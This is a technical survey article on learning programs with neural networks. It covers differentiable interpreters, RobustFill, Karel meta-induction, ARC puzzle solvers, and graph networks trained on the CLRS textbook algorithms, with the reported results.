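Giving gradient descent more parts than a solution needs can help it find one. Building a NAND gate requires two simpler gates and two wires. With exactly those parts, 36% of runs succeeded, and with a third gate and a third wire, 60% did. Spare parts also made the full adder easier to find, and the redundant gates could be removed afterwards. SKETCH, by contrast, generally slowed down as the problem grew. Gaunt and colleagues suspect that similar redundancy explains how the NRAM could learn linked lists when their own gradient method could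 not. The NRAM runs all of its modules at every step, so it may be able to develop several partial solutions in parallel.

### Languages that blur less

The choice of programming language also affects how much uncertainty spreads. *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters* (Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with memory. Suppose each of two instructions has a 50% chance of storing a value in the next free cell. After both have run, the next free cell is 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so later values spread over several cells and mix.

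Feser and colleagues made four changes, inspired by functional programming, a style in which programs do not overwrite data:

- Every step gets its own memory cell, whether or not it stores anything.
- Ready-made loops over lists replace jumps to arbitrary lines.
- Each instruction writes to its own register, so it cannot destroy earlier results.
- Integers, pointers and true-or-false values have separate storage, so an instruction cannot confuse them.

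Each task had 300 training runs, each with five examples, and a run counted as successful if its final program was also right on 25 test inputs. The comparison system, λ², uses discrete search to find programs for lists and similar data.

| Task | Jumps, as in assembly code | Simple loop | Ready-made list operations | All four changes | λ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a list | 0% | 15.7% | 43.7% | 100% | solved |
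| Reverse a list | 0% | 86.3% | 41.3% | 48.3% | solved |
| Sum of a list | 0% | 32.7% | 30.7% | 91.7% | solved |

These programs were very short. Extra room had helped with circuits, but when Feser and colleagues allowed longer programs here, the number of candidates grew from about 10⁷ to 10²⁰, and the success rate with all four changes fell to 18% for reversing and 38% for summing.

λ² solved ten of the 13 tasks with the larger limits, typically in milliseconds. Gradient descent in the language with all four changes also found at least one correct program on ten tasks, but on four of them at most 3% of runs succeeded. Gradient descent solved the three tasks that λ² missed, each in at least one version of the language. The simple-loop version succeeded in 23% of runs at finding the second-to-last item. Only one run out of 300 succeeded at finding the last position of a given value.

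The experiments also support using source code rather than a neural controller. Almost every program that fitted its five examples was also right on the test inputs. Feser and colleagues then trained a simplified NRAM to find the length of a list. With fewer than 50 training examples, it had some success only when they gave it just the modules that a perfect solution needs.

### When the input is not clean

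Supporters of differentiable interpreters reply that TerpreT tested only the search for a program from clean, discrete examples. Constraint solvers need input encoded as constraints, and they provide no signal for training a network that reads text or images. A differentiable interpreter can train such a network because the error in the final answer passes back through the program to the network. Feser and colleagues expect the approach to be useful for perception, noisy data and hints in natural language, but their experiments include none of these.

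Bošnjak and colleagues combined an LSTM with a Forth sketch to solve school word problems, such as finding how many roses a florist has after starting with 50, selling 15 and picking 21 more. The LSTM reads the story, and the sketch orders up to three numbers and chooses two operations. Both train together from the final answers. The system got 96.0% of problems right. A sequence-to-sequence network got 95.0%, and a version of that network with extra generated data reached 98.5%, but it learned from equations that people had written out. Joint training therefore worked without requiring people to label equations. The search for a program was easy, though, since the sketch allows at most 6 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 192 combinations of orderings and operations.

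Another option is to use gradient descent only for the part of the problem it suits. The π-machine, described in *Using Program Induction to Interpret Transition System Dynamics* (Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2017), searches for short formulas that explain recorded behaviour, such as the swing of a pendulum. Gradient descent tunes the numerical constants, while A* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, decides how to extend the formula. The gradients also guide the A* search, because the π-machine expands the part of the formula with the largest gradient.

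The program can also be fixed entirely. *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (Petersen, 2022) makes known procedures such as sorting and finding shortest paths differentiable, so that a network that supplies their input can learn from their output. Only the network is trained, so there is no search for source code.

### Learning the instruction set as well

People designed the instruction set in all the systems that search for code. While other researchers trained networks to write code as text, Macfarlane and Bonnet returned to gradient search in 2025 with the latent program network, which has no instruction set. An encoder compresses a few examples of a task into a single list of numbers, the latent program. A decoder takes this list and a new input and produces the output in one pass. At test time, gradient descent can adjust the latent program until the decoder reproduces the examples,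 without changing the network's weights. But the decoder does the same amount of computation for every program, and these networks are poor at combining familiar operations in new ways.

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, describes a successor that learns its own instructions. The Neural Language Interpreter, or NLI, represents a program as a sequence of tokens from a learned vocabulary. For each position t, the encoder computes a score for every token and turns the scores lₜ into probabilities

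zₜ = softmax((lₜ + gₜ)/τ),

where gₜ is random noise. The temperature τ falls during training, which pushes the mixture towards a single token. One network then executes the program token by token, so a longer program gets more computation. A special skip token leaves the current result unchanged, which allows programs of different lengths.

During training, the encoder infers a program from all but one of a task's examples, and the interpreter predicts the output of the remaining one. A penalty on the number of different tokens encourages reuse. At test time, gradient descent starts from several variations on the encoder's program and adjusts the numbers that represent the tokens until the program reproduces the given examples' outputs.

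The main tests used lists of 20 items. In one, the networks trained on shifting a list by one to five places and had to shift it by six to ten. Another reversed the difficulty, with training on shifts of seven to nine and tests on one to three. In the third, the networks trained on single operations and had to apply two in a row. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* reports these accuracies, averaged over three seeds:

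| Method | Longer shifts | Shorter shifts | Two operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reads the examples | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Further training of the weights at test time | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Latent program network | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Latent program network with gradient search | 3% | 0% | 29% |
| NLI, first guess only | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| NLI, random samples from the encoder | 10% | 0% | 23% |
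| NLI with gradient search | 99% | 100% | 91% |

Every method scored at least 95% on tasks like those in training, so the differences appear only on new kinds of programs. The NLI's first guess was no better than the other methods, and it needed both the learned instructions and the gradient search to outperform them.

The learned programs are partly readable. Token 231 shifts the list by one place and token 476 by two. The encoder writes a shift of five as 231 476 476. For a shift of eight, which never occurred in training, the search found 231 231 231 231 476 476. Nobody defined these tokens, so people have to infer their meanings from their effects.

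The full system averaged 97% accuracy on the new programs. Accuracy fell to 24% without the skip token, and to between 1% and 5% without step-by-step execution or when either the program or the interpreter's intermediate results were no longer discrete. High accuracy therefore depends on keeping the representation close to discrete, even though the search moves through continuous mixtures.

These tests show generalisation to longer programs but not to longer inputs, because every list had 20 items. They also leave TerpreT's question open for learned languages. The main comparison includes random sampling from the encoder but no systematic discrete search over the learned tokens. A program of six tokens that shift by one or two places would not be hard to find with such a search.

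DeepCoder is a more varied set of tasks in which short programs filter, sort and transform lists of integers. On these tasks, the NLI was competitive with ExeDec, a system that trains on the correct programs. The NLI handled longer programs and new combinations better than the latent program network, but did worse when familiar operations came in a new order or when a task needed new ones.

Gradient search at test time takes a lot of compute, and on the two-operation task accuracy depended on how many steps and starting points the search could use. The language is also limited. Each step executes exactly one token, so it cannot have a general "add k" instruction with k supplied separately, and programs have no branches. TerpreT's assembly language already had instructions with arguments and conditional jumps in 2016.

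## Hidden programs against written programs: spreadsheets, Karel and ARC

The differentiable interpreters of 2016 needed a new gradient search for every program. Another approach trains one network in advance on very many small programming problems, so that it can handle a new problem from a few examples. The network can either write source code for an ordinary interpreter to run (synthesis) or output the answers directly, with the procedure hidden inside the network (induction). Researchers can therefore compare the two using the same examples, the same tests and almost the same network.

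### Filling in a spreadsheet column

Excel's FlashFill feature completes a column from a few examples. If the user turns "DOUG Q. Macklin" into "Macklin, Doug" and "Laura Jane Jones" into "Jones, Laura", FlashFill should turn "Steve P. Green (9)" into "Green, Steve". In *RobustFill*, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) trained one network to write a program that fills in such a column and another to write the missing entries directly.

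The programs use a small language for editing text. A program joins pieces end to end, and each piece is a fixed string, a part of the input or the result of a function such as changing the case. In simplified notation, the program for the names is

last word + "," + " " + Capitalise(first word).

There are about 30 million possible pieces, and a program can join many of them, so trying every program is out of the question.

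Only a few hundred real tasks were available, far too few for training, so Devlin and colleagues drew random programs of up to ten pieces, generated random strings that each program could process, and ran the programs to get the outputs. The networks trained on 256 million programs with four examples each. Random strings look nothing like names or addresses, but Devlin and colleagues argue that the networks learned what the functions do, which does not depend on the kind of text.

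Both networks are LSTMs with attention. They read the four examples separately and combine the results before choosing each symbol. The network that writes code chooses from 430 program tokens, while the induction network also reads the new input and chooses characters.

The code writer can consider several programs by using beam search, which keeps the k most probable unfinished programs, extends each with the possible next tokens, and again keeps the k most probable. The system then runs the finished programs on the four examples and returns the most probable one that reproduces all of them. An improved version also runs unfinished programs and discards those that are already wrong. For example, if the output should be "Green, Steve", an unfinished program that produces "Steve" can't be correct, because later pieces can only add text at the end.

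The test set contained 205 tasks from real spreadsheets. Each task had six further strings and counted as solved only if all six outputs were exactly right. The induction network solved 53%. The code-writing network did about as well with k = 1 but solved 81% with k = 100, so writing code helped only when the system could check several programs. Searching more widely did not help the induction network, which cannot test its candidates. The best code-writing network, with k = 1,000 and the check on unfinished programs, solved 92%, compared with 34% for the best earlier neural system.

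A program can fit the examples and still be wrong. In one task, reformatting international phone numbers, many different programs fitted the four examples.

The gap also depends on whether one counts whole tasks or individual strings. The induction network got some but not all of the six strings right on 33% of tasks, compared with fewer than 10% for the code writers. When individual strings were counted, the code writer's lead shrank to 10 percentage points. Filling a whole column requires every row to be right, but an induction network could still be useful for suggesting one cell at a time.

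Devlin and colleagues also added typing errors to the examples. They had trained the networks on examples with errors, and they let the system choose the program whose outputs came closest to the examples instead of requiring an exact match. Each wrong character lowered the accuracy of both kinds of network by about 2 percentage points. Excel's FlashFill, which solved 92% of the clean tasks, depends on exact matches and became almost useless after one or two errors. So the tolerance for errors came from the neural networks, whether or not they wrote code. However, *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) notes that purely neural synthesis does not guarantee correctness.

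### Karel: how many examples does a hidden program need?

In *Neural Program Meta-Induction*, Devlin, Bunel and colleagues (2017) studied how best to train an induction network when examples are scarce. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and places markers. Karel has loops and if-statements but no variables. The network receives pairs of grids from before and after a program runs, and must predict what the same program would do to a new grid. It outputs the changes, such as the robot's new position and any added markers. The grids measure from 2 to 20 cells a side, so the network cannot succeed by memorising one route.

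They compared four methods:

- Plain training starts from random weights and uses only examples of the new task.
- Adaptation takes a network trained on a related task and continues training it on the new one.
- Meta-induction trains one network on a million tasks. The network reads five solved examples together with the new grid, and its weights stay fixed when the task changes.
- Adapted meta-induction continues to train that network on the new task. Nine-tenths of each batch still comes from other tasks, to prevent overfitting.

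The best choice depends on the number of examples of the new task:

| Examples of the new task | Recommended method | Other data required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | Meta-induction | At least 100,000 tasks with a few examples each |
| 20 to 100 | Adapted meta-induction | The same |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Adaptation | At least one related task with 1,000 or more examples |
| Over 10,000 | Plain training | None |

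Microsoft Research's *New Meta-learning Techniques for Neural Program Induction* reports that, with fewer than ten examples, meta-induction got nearly 40% of new grids exactly right, while plain training got none. These figures use the lenient way of counting, which scores each output separately. Meta-induction needed a million background tasks to reach this accuracy, which dropped significantly with 100,000.

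More surprisingly, the earlier training became a handicap when there were many examples of the new task. From about 1,000 examples, adapted meta-induction did worse than adaptation from a single related task. It caught up when Devlin and colleagues reset the network to random weights before training it on the new task. The original weights had suited a whole family of tasks moderately well, but gradient descent could not get from them to a very good solution for one task.

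No network in this study wrote code, so the results do not show whether synthesis would have done better. Devlin and colleagues were also interested in tasks that are hard to write a program for. Their example is a drone that learns from demonstrations to fly around a forest, photograph any deer it sees and return home.

### Two ways to solve an ARC puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, is a much more varied test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same rule, and the solver must produce the exact output for a new grid, usually within two attempts. The rules involve ideas such as counting, symmetry, gravity and finding a path. ARC researchers call writing a program "induction" and predicting the grid directly "transduction", so their "induction" is what RobustFill calls synthesis.

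Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, repeated the RobustFill comparison on these puzzles. They wrote 100 Python programs, each of which solves one puzzle and generates new input grids for it. A language model then recombined the ideas in these programs into 100,000 new puzzles. They trained two copies of an open language model with 8 billion parameters, one to write the Python program and the other to output the grid. A combined system used the first network's answer if any of its programs fitted the examples, and the second network's answer otherwise.

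The table gives the share of 400 test puzzles that each system solved. The last column is calculated from the other scores. The combined system always takes its answer from one of the two networks, so the share that both networks solved can be at most the sum of their scores minus the combined score.

| Version | Code writer | Grid predictor | Combined | Solved by both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
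| 100,000 training puzzles | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% | 5.1% |
| The same number, with puzzle ideas from a stronger model | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% | 7.5% |
| Largest version | 38.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% | 24.3% |
| Largest version with a small computing budget | 14.0% | 32.3% | 36.5% | 9.8% |

In the first version, most of the solved puzzles were solved by only one of the two networks. When Li and colleagues retrained the networks with different random seeds, each kind still solved much the same puzzles, so the difference was not just luck. The largest version's combined score came close to the average person's 60.2%, though the best people solved 97.8%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's contest, describes the same pattern among the entries. Submissions of either kind alone scored around 40% at best, and all the top scores came from combinations.

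Code was better for counting and for rules with several parts, while direct prediction was better for judgments such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that code did better on rules with several parts because exact rules can build on one another, whereas approximations become less accurate when one builds on another.

The two networks also benefited from extra computation in different ways. The code writer sampled up to 20,000 programs per puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. With only a few hundred programs per puzzle, it lost most of its accuracy, as the last row shows. The grid predictor cannot check its answer against the examples, but it can train further on them, much like adapted meta-induction in Karel. This training raised its score from 29.1% to 39.3%, and comparing its predictions across altered versions of each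 puzzle raised it to 43.0%.

About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples still gave a wrong answer for the new grid. In roughly half of these cases, most of the other fitting programs were right, so a majority vote could correct the error.

### Language models that write code and run it

RobustFill needed a special programming language and hundreds of millions of artificial programs for training. Large language models are trained on a great deal of human code, so they can write in an ordinary language such as Python. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt asked GPT-4o for many Python programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, his method scored 42%, against 21% for Claude 3.5. The two results come from different models, so the gap is not due only to writing code.

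A coding agent writes a program, runs it, and uses any error message or wrong output to revise the code. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls such loops the defining theme of 2025. That year the contest moved to a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, and the best entry solved 24%. Running programs also lets a system compare them when the right answer is unknown. Chaudhuri describes how AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, generates extra inputs, groups the programs that behave alike on them, and picks one from each group.

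Finished code also takes little compute to reuse. A program for a spreadsheet column can process a million rows without the network, while an induction network has to run for every row and can make a new mistake each time. DreamCoder, another system in Chaudhuri's survey, reuses parts of programs by collecting recurring pieces of its solutions in a library. On physics formulas, it built operations such as vector addition from basic list functions and used them in later tasks.

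People can also read the code and see what went wrong. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses programs to explain people's mistakes on ARC. One puzzle requires finding which of eight rotations and reflections of a pattern fits the surrounding cells. A program that reproduces a common wrong answer is a shortened version of the correct one that applies a single fixed transformation instead of searching for the one that fits.

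A program written as source code does not always express a real rule, though. SOAR, a system that improves a language model by training it on its own attempts to write ARC programs, reached up to 52% on the original puzzles. Some of its programs were lookup tables written in Python, which measured the input grid and returned an answer copied from the examples. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), the paper on SOAR, notes that they are easy to filter out by checking whether a program's output already appears in its code. There is no such simple check for a lookup table inside a network's weights.

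### The contest in 2026

Recent language models can reason at length before they output a grid, which has narrowed the gap. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, asked three leading models for up to 29 answers per puzzle. Some answers came from code, some from reasoning about the grid as text and some from a picture of it. On the 130 harder test grids that received all 29 attempts, code solved 18 that text missed, and text solved 7 that code missed. Land's other counts imply that code solved 95 in total, text 84, and both 77. Code therefore solved more than nine-tenths of the grids that text solved, a far greater overlap than in the first experiment by Li and colleagues. Code had 11 attempts and text had 8, so the extra attempts may explain part of code's lead.

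GPT-5.2, one of the three models that produced the attempts, then compared them all and chose the final answers. The system scored 72.9% on hidden puzzles, when the best single model scored 54.2%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 85.0%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

Code remains useful for systems that have to run on limited hardware. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, tested open models on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using four graphics cards for at most twelve hours. A 4-billion-parameter model that was trained further on each puzzle and predicted grids directly averaged 33.1%. A 27-billion-parameter reasoning model that also wrote a Python program after each answer and checked it on the examples scored 44.0%. A still larger model with a tool for checking programs scored highest, at 56.7%. The models differ too much in size to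 compare the two approaches fairly, but Nguyen and Trinh found that when a program passed the check, its answer was usually right.

The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. When it came out in March 2026, the best reported score for a leading model was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved between requests and 62.7% when it could only keep notes. *Tycho* (2026) describes agents that write a game's rules as a runnable program. GPT-6.2 models used 4% to 6% fewer moves this way than when they reasoned directly, and Claude models used 6% to 14% fewer in one set-up. Some agents that reasoned directly, without writing out the rules as a program, still wrote their own search code.

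### Where hidden programs keep an advantage

Some rules are easier to see than to write down. In one of Land's puzzles, the solver has to magnify a small region of the grid. Seven of ten attempts from a picture were right, compared with one of eight from text and none of eleven from code. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) makes the same point about program search that uses hand-written rules of thumb, which struggles when a scene can be interpreted in almost limitless ways.

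Plain language can also express a rule more loosely than code. In September 2025, a system that repeatedly revised instructions in English scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, and one that revised Python programs scored 26.0%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The English system cost nearly eight times as much. Its instructions are readable, but a language model has to carry them out, so they are less exact than code.

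A hidden procedure can also fit in a very small network. One with 7 million parameters, which refines its answer by running repeatedly, reached about 45% on the original ARC puzzles, not far below SOAR's 52%.

When measurements are noisy, a readable program may be slightly less accurate than a neural network. Chaudhuri gives the example of a program that uses video measurements to detect when one laboratory mouse sniffs another. Roughly, it reports a sniff if the mice are close together or if their accelerations are similar. Its accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a recurrent network whose rule nobody can read.

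## Graph neural networks trained on textbook algorithms

Neural algorithmic reasoning starts from a known rule, whereas RobustFill and the ARC systems have to infer one from a few examples. The trainer picks a textbook algorithm, such as a method for finding shortest paths, and aims to train a network that can execute it on inputs larger than those in training. Most of these networks are graph neural networks, which work on nodes connected by edges. Since 2022, researchers have tested them on a shared set of 30 algorithms, and the best average score has risen from about 60% to about 97%. The highest scores now come from networks trained without the algorithms' intermediate steps, which the field had long considered essential.

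### Messages and shortest paths

A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers, the state hᵥ, for every node v. At each step, every node collects messages from its neighbours u and updates its state:

mᵥ = AGG M(hᵤ, hᵥ, eᵤᵥ), taken over all neighbours u,

hᵥ ← U(hᵥ, mᵥ).

Here eᵤᵥ describes the edge from u to v, and M and U are small trainable networks. AGG combines any number of messages regardless of their order, for example by taking their sum, average or maximum. All nodes share M and U, so the network can run on a graph of any size, much as the Neural GPU applies one rule to a grid of any length.

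The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source to every node, works in a similar way. Each node keeps an estimate d, which starts at 0 for the source and at infinity for the others. At every step,

dᵥ ← min(dᵥ, dᵤ + wᵤᵥ), taken over all neighbours u,

where w is the length of an edge. Suppose the source S has an edge of length 1 to A and one of length 4 to B, A has an edge of length 2 to B, and B has an edge of length 1 to C. After the first step, the estimates are 1 for A, 4 for B and still infinity for C. In the second step, B receives the proposals 0 + 4 = 4 from S and 1 + 2 = 3 from A, and keeps 3. C receives 4 + 1 = 5, because B sent its old estimate, and lowers this to 3 + 1 = 4 one step later.

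Each operation has a counterpart in the network:

| Bellman–Ford | Graph neural network |
|---|---|
| Estimate dᵤ | State hᵤ |
| Add the length of the edge | Message M |
| Take the smallest proposal | Aggregation AGG |
| Keep the old estimate if it is smaller | Update U |

A network that aggregates with a maximum can find the minimum by sending negative numbers, since max(−4, −3) = −3.

Researchers call such a match algorithmic alignment. According to a 2019 theorem by a team at MIT, described in the essay in The Gradient, the more closely a network's parts follow an algorithm's structure, the fewer examples it needs to learn the algorithm. Alignment concerns how easily a network learns an algorithm, rather than whether it can represent one. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) shows that almost any type of network can approximate shortest-path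 computation at a moderate size, so the types differ mainly in what they learn in training.

### Why a minimum extrapolates better than a sum

If the network takes a minimum, M only has to learn d + w, a linear function that networks can often extrapolate well beyond the range of their training data. Adding longer routes to a node also leaves the minimum unchanged.

If the network instead adds up its messages, B gets 4 + 3 = 7, which could just as well have come from 5 and 2. M and U then need an encoding in which the smallest value survives the addition. One possibility is

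−(1/β) log Σ exp(−β(dᵤ + wᵤᵥ)),

which is close to the minimum when β is large. But its error depends on the number of neighbours. With β = 5, two proposals of 3 give 2.86 and fifty proposals of 3 give 2.22. A network trained on nodes with few neighbours could learn to correct for this and still be wrong on nodes with many.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, measured a related effect on breadth-first search, which finds all nodes one edge from the source, then all those two edges away, and so on. When each node in their network averaged its neighbours' states, all 23 training runs gave perfect results on large graphs that were both deep and dense. When the nodes summed the states instead, only 8 of 23 runs did.

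The Gradient essay lists two other choices that helped early path-finding networks work on inputs five times larger than those in training. One was to apply the same block repeatedly instead of stacking different layers, so the network could run more steps on larger graphs. The other was to train the network on the algorithm's state after every step.

### Thirty algorithms from one textbook

Early studies used their own tasks and data, which made them hard to compare. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, drew a common set of tasks from *Introduction to Algorithms*, a textbook known as CLRS after its four authors. From 94 algorithms and data structures they removed:

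- NP-hard problems, because they needed reliable correct answers for large inputs
- tasks with numerical answers, whose scores would depend on how a network represents numbers
- data structures that don't solve a task by themselves
- algorithms that need extra memory as they run, such as merge sort.

The CLRS benchmark contains 30 algorithms, 12 of them for graphs and the rest for sorting, searching, scheduling, text, geometry and similar tasks. Every input becomes a graph. A list to be sorted has one node per item, and a text has one node per character. Each node's position is given as a number between 0 and 1. The answer is often a set of pointers. For shortest paths, each node points to the previous node on its route, and for sorting, each item points to the one before it in the sorted order.

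The benchmark also supplies execution traces, which it calls hints. For insertion sort they include the current order and the positions the algorithm is working on. An encoder turns the input and the current hints into node states, a graph neural network called the processor carries out one step, and a decoder predicts the next hints and finally the answer. Training minimises

L = L(answer) + Σₜ L(hints at step t).

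At test time the network has to continue from its own predicted hints.

In the usual set-up, training inputs have up to 16 nodes and test inputs have 64. The score counts individual outputs, such as pointers, not whole answers. If errors were independent, a score of 97% would mean that only about 14% of answers with 64 pointers were entirely correct.

### From 60% to 97%

The first networks did well only on inputs of the size they were trained on. In *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022) raised the best average score on 64-node inputs by more than 20 percentage points, to about 80%. They continuously generated new training examples of mixed sizes and had the network use its own predicted hints during training, as it does at test time. They replaced the evenly spaced position numbers with random ones in the same order, so that the network couldn't rely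 on the spacing it saw in small inputs. For sorting, they added a decoder that favours valid orderings.

They then trained a single processor on all 30 algorithms, with a small encoder and decoder for each. On average it matched the 30 specialised networks. But the specialised networks were very uneven, scoring 99.9% on breadth-first search and 0.5% on quickselect, which finds the k-th smallest item in a list. Some results also varied greatly between training runs. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) repeated the task of finding nodes whose removal splits a graph and reported an average of 68% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points.

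Later systems with hints improved more slowly. In *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026), Huang, Peng and colleagues hid some of the current hints and trained the encoder to restore them from the rest. In depth-first search, for example, a node with a discovery time but no finishing time must still be in progress. Training this way raised their average from 83.6% to 88.4%, although the higher figure uses the best of five hiding rates.

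The next large jump came from changing what the network keeps in memory. Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, gave every ordered pair of nodes its own state R. The design follows the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest distances D between all pairs by trying each node j as a stopover between i and k:

D(i, k) ← min(D(i, k), D(i, j) + D(j, k)).

FloydNet replaces the addition and the minimum with attention. For each stopover j, it computes a key and a value from R(i, j) and R(j, k). The query comes from the state R(i, k), and the result is a weighted average over all j. FloydNet learns how to combine two relations and which stopovers matter, and it processes all stopovers at once. Its average score rose from 90.1% with the benchmark's fixed training set to 96.6% with unlimited new examples. The largest gain was in matching text with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, from 27%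 to 99%.

The network in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) also keeps a state for every pair of nodes, but half of its channels count the intermediate nodes that pass two learned tests. These channels output only comparisons between the counts. The network's block has about 147,000 parameters, compared with 73 million for a 32-layer FloydNet.

| System | Hints in training | Average at 64 nodes |
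|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | 80.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | 88.4% |
| FloydNet, 2026 | On 10 of 30 tasks | 96.6% |
| FloydNet, 2026 | No | 94.8% |
| Mohsenvand, one network per task, 2026 | No | 97.0% |
| Mohsenvand, one network for all tasks, 2026 | No | 97.2% |

Mohsenvand also reports an average of 98.0% for a combination of two designs, using the better one for each task. Some of these choices were made after seeing the results, and the average is 94.8% with the choices registered in advance.

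### Do hints help?

Veličković and colleagues considered hints fundamental to progress, but FloydNet's results with them are mixed. Hints raised its score on six algorithms, including depth-first search (from 75.1% to 100%), but lowered it on many others, such as binary search (from 94.5% to 24.7%) and Floyd–Warshall (from 96.2% to 64.2%). The version with hints ran out of memory on nine algorithms.

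This was not an equal contest. Predicting hints takes so much memory that the networks with hints had 8 layers, while those without had 32 to 80. But Yu and colleagues also list results for three older networks, and these mostly did worse with hints too. The table shows the percentage of correct nodes on random graphs with 160 nodes, without and then with hints:

| Task | FloydNet | GIN | PGN | RecGNN |
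|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100 / 100 | 99.3 / 95.1 | 99.5 / 99.6 | 99.5 / 99.3 |
| Depth-first search | 60.6 / 26.4 | 19.7 / 20.0 | 29.9 / 26.9 | 18.7 / 13.5 |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 99.3 / 75.2 | 84.3 / 53.3 | 97.2 / 92.0 | 76.0 / 25.0 |
| Minimum spanning tree | 97.6 / 38.9 | 77.6 / 49.5 | 84.6 / 75.6 | 66.6 / 25.7 |

Yu and colleagues extended the tests to 256 nodes, where FloydNet again generally did better without hints. In depth-first search, hints gave a large advantage at 64 nodes but no advantage at 160 nodes.

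One likely reason is that hints prescribe a sequence of steps designed for a computer that does one thing at a time. Binary search saves comparisons by repeatedly halving the range in which the target can lie. A network that processes every item at once can compare them all with the target in one step, so it does not need to learn to halve the range. Hints also create a chain of predictions, in which an early mistake affects every later step, and the chain often gets longer as the input grows.

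Some algorithms do seem to need many steps in sequence. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before turning back, so each move depends on the earlier ones. Mohsenvand shows that, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, no network of this kind can reproduce the search's order on every graph if the number of steps grows only like a power of the logarithm of the graph's size. Hints are still not necessary. Without them, Mohsenvand's general network got 73% of pointers right after a small number of steps, and a version that carried only yes-or-no values between steps, and took as many steps as there were nodes, got every graph with 64, 96 and 128 nodes right.

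### An insertion sort that finishes too early

A network can also learn to produce answers while learning little from the hints it receives. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the benchmark's official network on insertion sort. During 1,000 training updates, the error on the answers fell quickly while the error on the hints hardly changed. They then applied the final decoder to the node states after every step to see how early the answer could be decoded.

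Insertion sort takes one item at a time and moves it left to its place among the items already sorted. On the 64 test lists of 16 items, it finished at step 14 or 15. The network's states already gave a fully sorted list for 13 of them at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. The network must have been doing something other than insertion sort.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos don't identify the other procedure, but the network's design allows a shortcut. The processor connects every item to every other, and each item has to point to its predecessor. In principle, one round of messages is enough, because each item can ignore the larger items and take the maximum of the smaller ones. This is a legitimate way to sort, and it suits this network better than the textbook method. The shortcut is a problem only if the aim is a network that follows insertion sort, or if it fails on longer lists. The network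 of Ibarz and colleagues got 87% of pointers right on insertion sort with 64 items, so whatever procedure it used wasn't exact.

### Fitting every hint and still failing

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi studied the opposite case, in which networks do learn the hints. In breadth-first search, the hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far. The main version of their network also received each node's number of neighbours, which the algorithm doesn't need. Six of its 23 training runs failed on chains of up to 64 densely connected clusters, although these six networks had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs. They were correct at first, then marked nodes as reached before the search had got to them. One was correct until step 16 and by step 17 had marked all 1,024 nodes as reached.

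The cause was the hidden state that the network carries from step to step. Unusually large neighbour counts pushed this state away from its normal range until the decoder gave the wrong answer. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi replaced those counts with a typical value at test time, without changing the weights, all six networks became exact. The hints could not have prevented the problem, because 99% of the training graphs were at most five steps deep, so training gave the networks no information about what the hidden state should look like at step 16.

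Adding 200 dense graphs to the training set also removed every failure in this network. But networks without this input can fail too. On 1,600-node graphs from SALSA-CLRS, a version of the benchmark with larger and sparser graphs, one run of the older GIN network began at step 18 to mark nodes as reached before the algorithm had reached them.

### States from a finite list

In 2025 Rodionov and Prokhorenkova introduced discrete neural algorithmic reasoning, which restricts each node's hidden state to a few fixed values after every step so that it cannot drift. The network stores quantities such as distances separately. It uses hard attention, which means that each node reads only its best-scoring neighbour instead of a weighted average.

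This makes it possible to prove that a network is correct. In a simple breadth-first search, a node is either reached or unreached. If the attention scores depend only on these states, one can check that a reached neighbour always scores higher than an unreached one. The node and the neighbour it selects can each be in either state, which leaves four cases to check. The node's next state should be "reached" unless both are unreached. If these checks succeed, the network is correct after every step on a graph of any size, with any number of neighbours per node. Cai and colleagues used the same kind of argument for recursive addition.

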